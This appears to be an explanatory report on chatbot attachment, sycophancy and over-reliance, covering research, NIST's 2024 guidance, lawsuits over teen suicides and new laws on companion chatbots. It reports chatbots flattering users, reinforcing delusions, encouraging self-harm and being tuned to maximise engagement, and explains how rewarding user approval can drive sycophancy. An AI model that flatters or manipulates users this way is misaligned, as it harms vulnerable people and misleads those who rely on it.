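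Researchers had also reported both harms and benefits among Replika's users. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues analysed 582 posts from a Replika forum on Reddit and described users who became emotionally dependent on a companion and felt obliged to look after its supposed needs. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Neither study had a comparison group, so together they show that strong effects in both directions were plausible, but not which was more common.

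By March 2023, anyone worried about attachment to chatbots could have read how one companion app selected its replies for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by researchers at the company behind Chai, describes training a second model to predict, from users' past behaviour, which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message and sent the one this model scored highest. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

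*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, gave the fullest warning in April 2024, three months before the Profile. It has chapters on anthropomorphism, trust, manipulation and appropriate relationships. It warns, among other risks, that an assistant could exploit users' emotional dependence, or that a company could let people come to depend on a product without committing itself to their needs. It covers general assistants that plan and act for a user, so it treats attachment as a problem for more than companion apps.

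Stanford Law School published a commentary on the draft Profile a month later, predicting that people might use GPT-4o as a companion. In a postscript dated 21 May 2024, it added that a ChatGPT voice resembling the actress Scarlett Johansson's would make entanglement much more likely. The first prediction has held up well, but later studies of voice by OpenAI and MIT give only mixed support to the second.

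### OpenAI's own warning, 13 days later

On 8 August 2024, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's risks and how it was tested. In a section on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It also suggested that people who formed relationships with the model might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It added that a model that could remember users and do tasks for them could create "over-reliance and dependence".

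OpenAI admitted here that it knew of the risk. Its account was also more informative than NIST's sentence, because it described something testers had done, named features that might contribute to the risk, and gave a possible benefit as well as a harm. OpenAI probably reached these concerns independently, since it must have done much of the testing before the Profile came out. GPT-4o had been on the market for almost three months when the system card was published, and the card set no level of emotional reliance that would have delayed a release.

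### The Character.AI cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he died by suicide as a result of long, deeply intimate conversations with the app's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). JURIST noted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health.

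Setzer died in February 2024, five months before NIST published the Profile. The harm had therefore already happened when NIST wrote its warning, although the public did not yet know about it. The same is true of the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado in November 2023, over which her parents sued in 2025.

In May 2025, the judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The ruling was important for later plaintiffs, but it did not establish that the app had caused the death, because a judge deciding whether a case may proceed assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

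No trial tested these claims. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Megan Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants, who had also settled other families' cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the agreements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The defendants did not admit liability in those filings. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won.

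In October 2026, after the settlements, Kentucky released a less redacted version of its complaint against Character.AI. It alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users, some of them apparently children, to starve or injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safety measures in the meantime, so this is weak evidence of what users saw in 2025. Character.AI had also stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

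On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that a buyer might acquire records of users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. It also describes characters that could present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. NIST's warning about models that falsely claim to be human covers a similar problem.

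### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and kept talking to him about suicide when it should have stopped.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 court reply, it argued that he had been at risk long before he used the product, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. But in a blog post on the day the family sued, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This matters because people who are attached to a chatbot are likely to have long conversations with it, though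 the admission does not establish what happened in this case.

By 1 December 2026, a single judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for defective products. The families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect.

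One of the plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Mathias also first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, along with photo captions and questions about faith. Habib alleges that it later acted as a philosophy mentor and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when his son wrote about suicide. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that its talk of a "flourishing" mind had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If these accounts are accurate, neither Mathias Habib nor Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for companionship.

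Other suits fit NIST's claim about over-reliance better than its claim about entanglement. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. To decide whether either person over-relied on ChatGPT, a court would need to know what the chatbot wrote, what warnings came with it and what other advice the person had.

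In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. They filed in eight courts, but the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so the number of suits adds little to the evidence. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

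The growing number of lawsuits shows that many people believe chatbots harmed them or their relatives. Their number is a poor measure of how common the harm is, because publicity and promising rulings encourage new suits, and families who never look at a relative's chat history have no reason to sue.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI has admitted more about sycophancy than about any of the deaths. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

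In a second, longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse. As a simplified example of how the added signal could weaken the main one, suppose training scores each reply by a weighted average of its quality and users' approval.

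| Reply | Quality | Approval | Score with quality alone | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest reply over the flattering one when the score is based only on quality, but this preference reverses once approval makes up more than about 43% of the score.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. It also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much a year earlier.

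NIST's advice might not have prevented this mistake. Many of its actions on Human-AI Configuration ask for feedback, and feedback is what pushed the model towards flattery. Action MS-2.9-002, which asks organisations to document a model's "optimization objectives", would have been more useful. Someone who had to write down that the model would now be rewarded for pleasing users might have asked what else it would learn. NIST tagged that action with Information Integrity and Harmful Bias, not Human-AI Configuration.

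The problem was known before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They traced it partly to human raters, who tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. NIST could have included sycophancy without breaking its evidence rule.

The April update made existing sycophancy worse for a few days, but sycophancy was still common in the models that Cheng and colleagues tested later. The update is sometimes blamed for harms that it cannot explain. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing it, and some of the best-documented cases of delusion began after OpenAI withdrew it.

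### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

From the spring of 2025, journalists reported on people who came to believe, during long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a great discovery, uncovered a conspiracy or met a conscious being in the chatbot. The press often called this "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis.

One of the clearest cases is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose story *The New York Times* reported in August 2025. He had no history of mental illness. That May, a question about the number pi led to about 300 hours of conversation over three weeks, in which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He lost faith in the idea after Google's chatbot, Gemini, rated the chance that it was real as extremely low. He sued OpenAI in November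 2025.

Brooks's case is an unusually pure example of over-reliance. Unlike Ben, the imaginary user who checked only a fifth of his answers, Brooks checked repeatedly, but he did so with the system that had misled him, so he had almost no chance of spotting the error. Advice to "verify AI output" would not have helped him unless it specified checking elsewhere.

In other cases, the person was already ill. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. It is very hard to tell from a single case history whether the chatbot started an episode, prolonged it or was just what the person happened to be talking to. People have also built delusions around radio and television, but a chatbot answers, and a sycophantic one tends to agree. Such replies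 could plausibly reinforce a delusion, but case reports cannot show how often they do.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested this danger in August 2023, in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that a chatbot conversation can feel very much like talking to a person even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might feed a delusion. He presented a hypothesis without patient cases, so NIST had some reason to leave the idea out under its evidence rule. The Profile does not describe a system that gradually confirms a user's false beliefs.

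### How many users show signs of distress or attachment?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT, which then had about 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of users in a given week | Number, with 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

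These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect. If its method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 as attached, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The method could also miss attached users whose messages never show it.

The first two rows show how many people a bad response could reach, but they do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. About one in twenty American adults reports having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so many people in danger will write to a service this large even if it has no effect on them.

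The third row is the most relevant to NIST's claim because it concerns attachment to ChatGPT itself. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to ordinary fondness. However, a sign in one conversation is not a diagnosis, and a weekly figure does not show whether the same people are counted every week.

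OpenAI announced at the same time that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In its automated tests of difficult conversations about reliance, the latest version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. This shows that a developer can change how a model responds to an attached user, but testing the model cannot measure whether such users then become less dependent.

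### What NIST left out

NIST named attachment, anthropomorphism and over-reliance as risks, and all three appear in the later record of harms. But it left out much of what plaintiffs and researchers now consider most important.

| Later concern | What NIST wrote in July 2024 | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to companion apps | Named as a possible cause of "negative psychological impacts" | Studies of Replika users; the death in Belgium |
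| Attachment to general assistants | Not mentioned, though "GAI systems" includes them | The Google DeepMind paper of April 2024 |
| Children as users of companions | Nothing | Italy's order against Replika |
| Design that maximises engagement | Nothing | Chai's paper of March 2023 |
| Sycophancy | Nothing | Sharma and colleagues' study |
| Reinforced delusions | Nothing | Østergaard's editorial; the Chail case |
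| Poor responses to users in crisis | A short passage under a different risk | Research on companion apps, which NIST cited |

The Profile mentions children only as victims of abusive or fake images and does not discuss them as possible chatbot users. NIST refers to users' "engagement" with content once, when it discusses how propaganda spreads on social media.

NIST came close to foreseeing the harm in the last row. In its section on dangerous content, it warns that systems may recommend self-harm. Its remark there about users in distress comes from a 2023 Harvard Business School paper by De Freitas and colleagues on how companion chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. So NIST had read about companions that fail vulnerable users, and about users who become attached to companions, but it put the two in separate categories and did not connect them. Many of the later lawsuits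 are about people who confided in a chatbot because they were attached to it and then got a dangerous reply.

Some of the suggested actions could still have helped a careful developer anticipate these harms. In MP-3.4-006, NIST asks for tests with end users that cover "crisis situations", and in MP-1.1-003 it asks organisations to plan for "off-label use", which could reasonably include using a homework assistant as a confidant. Both carry the Human-AI Configuration tag. However, a developer could have followed the advice on crisis situations either by testing long conversations with distressed teenagers or by testing only how its chatbot responded to users in an earthquake.

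### Foresight, summary or broad wording?

The best evidence of foresight is GV-1.7-002, in which NIST told organisations to consider users' emotional entanglement with a system they are about to retire. Thirteen months later, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without warning, and users felt the kind of distress this action was meant to address. NIST also deserves credit for not confining entanglement to companion apps, and for listing it officially alongside chemical weapons when many companies would have regarded it as a curiosity. Yet even this action generalised from a known case, because Replika's users had already been distressed in 2023 when the company suddenly changed their companions.

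The category reads more naturally as a summary of known risks, since NIST excluded speculative ones and even the term "emotional entanglement" was older than the draft. If so, NIST is not to blame for failing to predict lawsuits or an update that went wrong. But a summary should cover the important known risks, so it is harder to excuse NIST for leaving out children, engagement and sycophancy. All three concerns were public, and at least two were backed by good evidence.

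A sceptic would reply that NIST's wording was too broad to be right or wrong, since "negative psychological impacts" could mean anything from an evening's sadness after an app update to a death. A testable forecast might have been that, within two years, families would sue the makers of both companion apps and general assistants over the deaths of teenagers. The Stanford commentary made a more modest testable forecast when it named GPT-4o, and that forecast proved correct.

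The second reading seems the most accurate for the category as a whole, but the sceptic is right about the sentence on harm. NIST recognised and named a real problem but gave companies no way to tell whether it was a minor complaint or a threat to life.

Hindsight makes this comparison a little unfair, because someone searching the literature of 2023 can easily pick out the warnings that came true and overlook the rest. The Google DeepMind paper runs to more than 250 pages, so it will contain more correct warnings than a twenty-word sentence, and also more that do not come true. A proper test would score every risk on each list, including those that never materialised, but nobody seems to have done this.

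NIST's record since 2024 is harder to defend than the original text. NIST promised to add to the Profile as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". OpenAI published its account of the April update and its estimates of user attachment in 2025, and experiments on sycophancy have followed. But the definition of Human-AI Configuration still mentions neither sycophancy nor children.

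## How do lawmakers and regulators now treat emotional dependence on chatbots?

NIST's advice on human-AI configuration is voluntary, but since 2024 several US states and China have made binding rules on some of the same concerns. The European Commission has proposed others. Most of these rules protect children, whom NIST did not discuss as chatbot users.

The Profile does not seem to have caused this. The main statutes in California and New York do not mention NIST, and legislators gave other reasons for them. According to the California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 243* (2025), that bill aims to address "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide and self-harm. Legislators named California's second law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI.

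| Concern | NIST's suggestion in 2024 | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users may not know they are talking to AI | Consider telling them | Twelve states require a notice |
| Human-like features | Track and document them | New York bans several for minors from 2027 |
| Users in crisis | Include crisis situations in tests | Twelve states require a crisis protocol |
| Emotional attachment | Consider it when retiring a system | The EU may ban features likely to cause dependence in minors |

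### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system, some only at the start and others repeatedly during long conversations. In Washington, providers must also stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to users of any age. All twelve laws also require a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help, and a provider usually cannot offer a chatbot in the state without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further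 steps for users whose crisis is severe or continues.

Ten of the laws add protections for minors, and New York has since passed a separate law protecting minors, which leaves Rhode Island as the only one of these states without any. Providers must generally take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, rewards for staying online and attempts to discourage a child from seeking an adult's help. Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. If a court read this literally, the law could become a ban on companion chatbots for minors, because a determined user can get a language model to say almost anything.

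Several states also forbid chatbots from posing as licensed mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to dietitians and lawyers, among others. A user who believes a chatbot is licensed may assume that somebody has tested its competence and could punish it for bad advice.

### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

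An operator must have a crisis protocol and publish its details. It must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, at least every three hours of continuous use, remind the child to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

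SB 243 has very little on attachment itself. A companion could tell a 13-year-old every evening that it had missed her, and its operator would still comply if it sent the reminders. California dealt with this in SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must, from 1 July 2027, take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

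- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming a special understanding of them;
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

By default, the operator must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

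Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The article also describes a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute is weaker, because it lets an operator give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead. The operator is strictly required to notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

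SB 1119 may also leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties start six months later. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, neither law will require operators to send children the three-hour reminders between January and June. The crisis protocol will remain compulsory throughout.

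### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires AI notices and crisis protocols for users of all ages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for under-18s, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some are obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others are part of how many chatbots ordinarily talk. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

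- suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- engage in "flattery or sycophancy";
- ask about the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt;
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before.

California's law forbids praise that is excessive for the context, but New York's has no such qualification and does not define flattery. Read literally, New York's law could stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old "I prefer your second opening paragraph", though "the second is clearer" would probably be lawful. It might also prevent a history pupil from interviewing a simulated Abraham Lincoln. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future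 of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warns that several categories are broad or undefined. How the law works in practice will depend largely on the state's attorney general, who can write detailed rules and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

S9051B has no provision for teenagers who are already attached to a companion chatbot. In January, a character that has told a girl for months that it cares about her may suddenly stop saying so, and may lose its memory of her grandmother's death. Replika's users suffered a similar loss in 2023. New York gave companies about nine weeks to prepare. Neither New York nor California required companies to warn users or help them through the change.

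### The EU, China, Italy and the FTC

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and member states can still change it. Article 14 would require providers of companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, providers could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety required it. They would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring.

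The Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots. In November 2025, the Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Many children under 13 already use AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while their parents estimated 26%. Among children of that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

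China's rules also address dependence in adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or creating dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, intervene in serious cases, remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. The final rules also bar virtual partners and relatives for minors. A company can judge dependence only by examining what people write, so these protections considerably reduce users' privacy.

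Italy acted against Replika under data protection law. After its order of February 2023, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 for lacking a valid legal basis for processing users' data, giving them inadequate privacy information and failing to check their ages. The authority did not have to prove that anyone had become dependent. It opened a second inquiry into how Luka had trained its model, but does not seem to have published a result.

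In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, made money from engagement and enforced age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, which does not require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law. By early December 2026, it did not seem to have published its findings. They could be valuable because the companies have years of usage records that outside researchers lack.

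### Where does companionship end and dependence begin?

Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a chatbot most evenings about her parents' divorce but still sees her friends. The chatbot tells her, "I'm always here for you." Under the EU proposal, the provider would have to judge whether its design was likely to make users like her dependent. In New York, that statement could be unlawful even if she never became dependent, because it implies a personal relationship.

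A rule about chatbot features is easier to enforce than one about emotional dependence, because an inspector can pose as a teenager and count the forbidden replies. Some of those replies will be harmless, however. A rule about dependence is closer to the actual harm, but companies can dispute it much more easily. Roeingh observes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old, and suggests some warning signs, such as a bot that acts upset when a child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable. Companies can test for these features, which have an obvious link to dependence.

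The evidence supports some of New York's bans better than others. Chatbots that claimed feelings increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults, but there is much less reason to think a chatbot's opinion of an essay would. The case for restricting memory is also fairly weak, because memory had little effect on closeness in that trial or in Akbulut and colleagues' study.

Forgetting can be dangerous too. Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells a system about suicidal thoughts one evening, and the system has no record of them the next day. The EU proposal has an exception for safety, and California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's 12-hour rule has no such exception, which seems to be a mistake that the attorney general or legislature should correct.

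### Do the laws cover general-purpose assistants?

Lawmakers and regulators need to cover general assistants to reach most of the people who seek emotional support from AI, because more of them choose general assistants than companion apps.

California's definition probably includes ChatGPT, which can hold a personal conversation over many sessions and is not used "only" for productivity. The definition depends on what a system is capable of, not on what its developer intended, though a company could still argue that its assistant was not built to meet social needs. New York's new law leaves less room for argument because it covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", apart from narrow tools and systems for internal business use. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate human conversation,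 and the EU proposal names general chatbots.

A rule this broad, even if written with companion chatbots in mind, also applies to homework helpers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State argued S9051B would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The law bans certain features, and minors may still use chatbots without them. But a company may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to remove the features. Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chats in 2025.

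### Do reminders that "this is an AI" work?

Most people who are attached to a companion chatbot already know it is a machine, so there is little reason to expect a reminder to change how they feel. Labels also made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy.

However, labels can affect how comforting a reply is. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written responses made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they thought a response came from AI. A reminder might therefore weaken attachment by making the chatbot less comforting, which would do more harm than good for someone with nobody else to talk to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeatedly reminding isolated users that their confidant is not human could distress them. The concern is plausible, but they did not test it in a trial.

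No published experiment seems to have tested the three-hour reminder itself. Its timing looks arbitrary, since a boy who chats with a companion for two hours and 50 minutes every night would never see the reminder, despite spending almost 20 hours a week in conversation. California's one-hour limit would affect him. The laws often combine a reminder that the chatbot is AI with a suggestion to take a break, but one may work without the other. A useful trial would give some users the first message, others the second, and the rest neither.

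### How could a provider test for slow harm?

Under SB 1119, an operator must assess risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Dependence may take months to develop, and by then the company will probably have released another version.

A proper trial would also need a lot of people. Suppose 2% of teenage users become dependent on the current version within six months, and the company wants to find out whether a new version would double that figure. The number of users needed in each of two randomly chosen groups is roughly:

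n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of dependence, and 7.84 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 2% and 4%, each group needs about 1,140 teenagers, before allowing for dropouts. OpenAI could easily recruit that many, but a small companion app might not have enough teenage users.

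A provider could instead begin with simulated users, such as a model playing a lonely 14-year-old over 50 sessions, and count the chatbot's replies that discourage her from leaving or from seeing friends. After release, it could follow real users for longer and check whether versions that did well in simulation produced less dependence. It would be unethical to give children a new feature that the provider suspected was harmful, but the provider could remove an existing feature from a random half of users first and compare the groups.

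The laws give companies only a limited incentive to do this. SB 1119 covers psychological harm only if it is "severe" and would affect a "reasonable child". A small rise in loneliness across millions of users, of the kind Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests, would not qualify, and harm to an unusually vulnerable child might not either. The law requires independent audits from 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. According to Whitford (2026), a bill from two Democrats in the US House would require developers to assess regularly whether their products foster emotional dependence.

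### What do critics object to?

One complaint is that the rules differ from state to state. The same compliment to a teenager could be lawful in California and unlawful in New York. A large company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, but a small one may stop operating in some states. Congress could replace the state laws with a single standard, but it has done little so far. One federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), passed committee in May 2026.

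Supporters can reply that the state laws share a common core and that their differences may be useful. If loneliness among teenagers changed in New York after January 2027 but not in neighbouring states, researchers would have some evidence of the law's effect. That comparison would fail if companies changed their products nationwide. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the effects of such laws after they are enacted and regulating design features rather than content.

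Another objection is to age checks, which companies need in order to treat children differently. In New York, a company must check that a user is an adult before providing any of the restricted features, and it can take the user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. Adults who refuse the check therefore get the version for children. If a method wrongly classified 5% of 4 million adult users as minors, 200,000 adults would also get that version. The law reduces the privacy risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately, with a few legal exceptions, and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or preserves anonymity. California lets companies avoid the checks by giving everyone the protections for children.

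Critics also fear that lonely people will lose a source of help, since companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. The US laws mostly don't restrict companion chatbots for adults, and they require chatbots to refer people in crisis to help. But New York's ban on unprompted questions about emotions could prevent a chatbot from asking a withdrawn child whether she is all right. According to Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group that supported the bill, more than 300 mental health practitioners in the state endorsed it. Their support deserves some weight, but the main trials recruited adults, so neither side can show how such a ban will affect teenagers.

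### Automation bias gets less attention

These laws deal far more with attachment than with people trusting wrong answers. The closest they come to addressing misplaced trust is the bans on posing as a professional and SB 1119's requirement that operators take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating children, unless the chatbots are regulated medical devices. The companion laws give almost no protection to an adult who asks an assistant about a medicine and accepts a false answer.

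Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and education. The EU has postponed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

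Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the students in Skitka's study deferred to an automated aid even though they knew it could fail. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. An employer could comply with all of this and still give a recruiter 200 applications to review in an afternoon, which would leave her little time to question the output.
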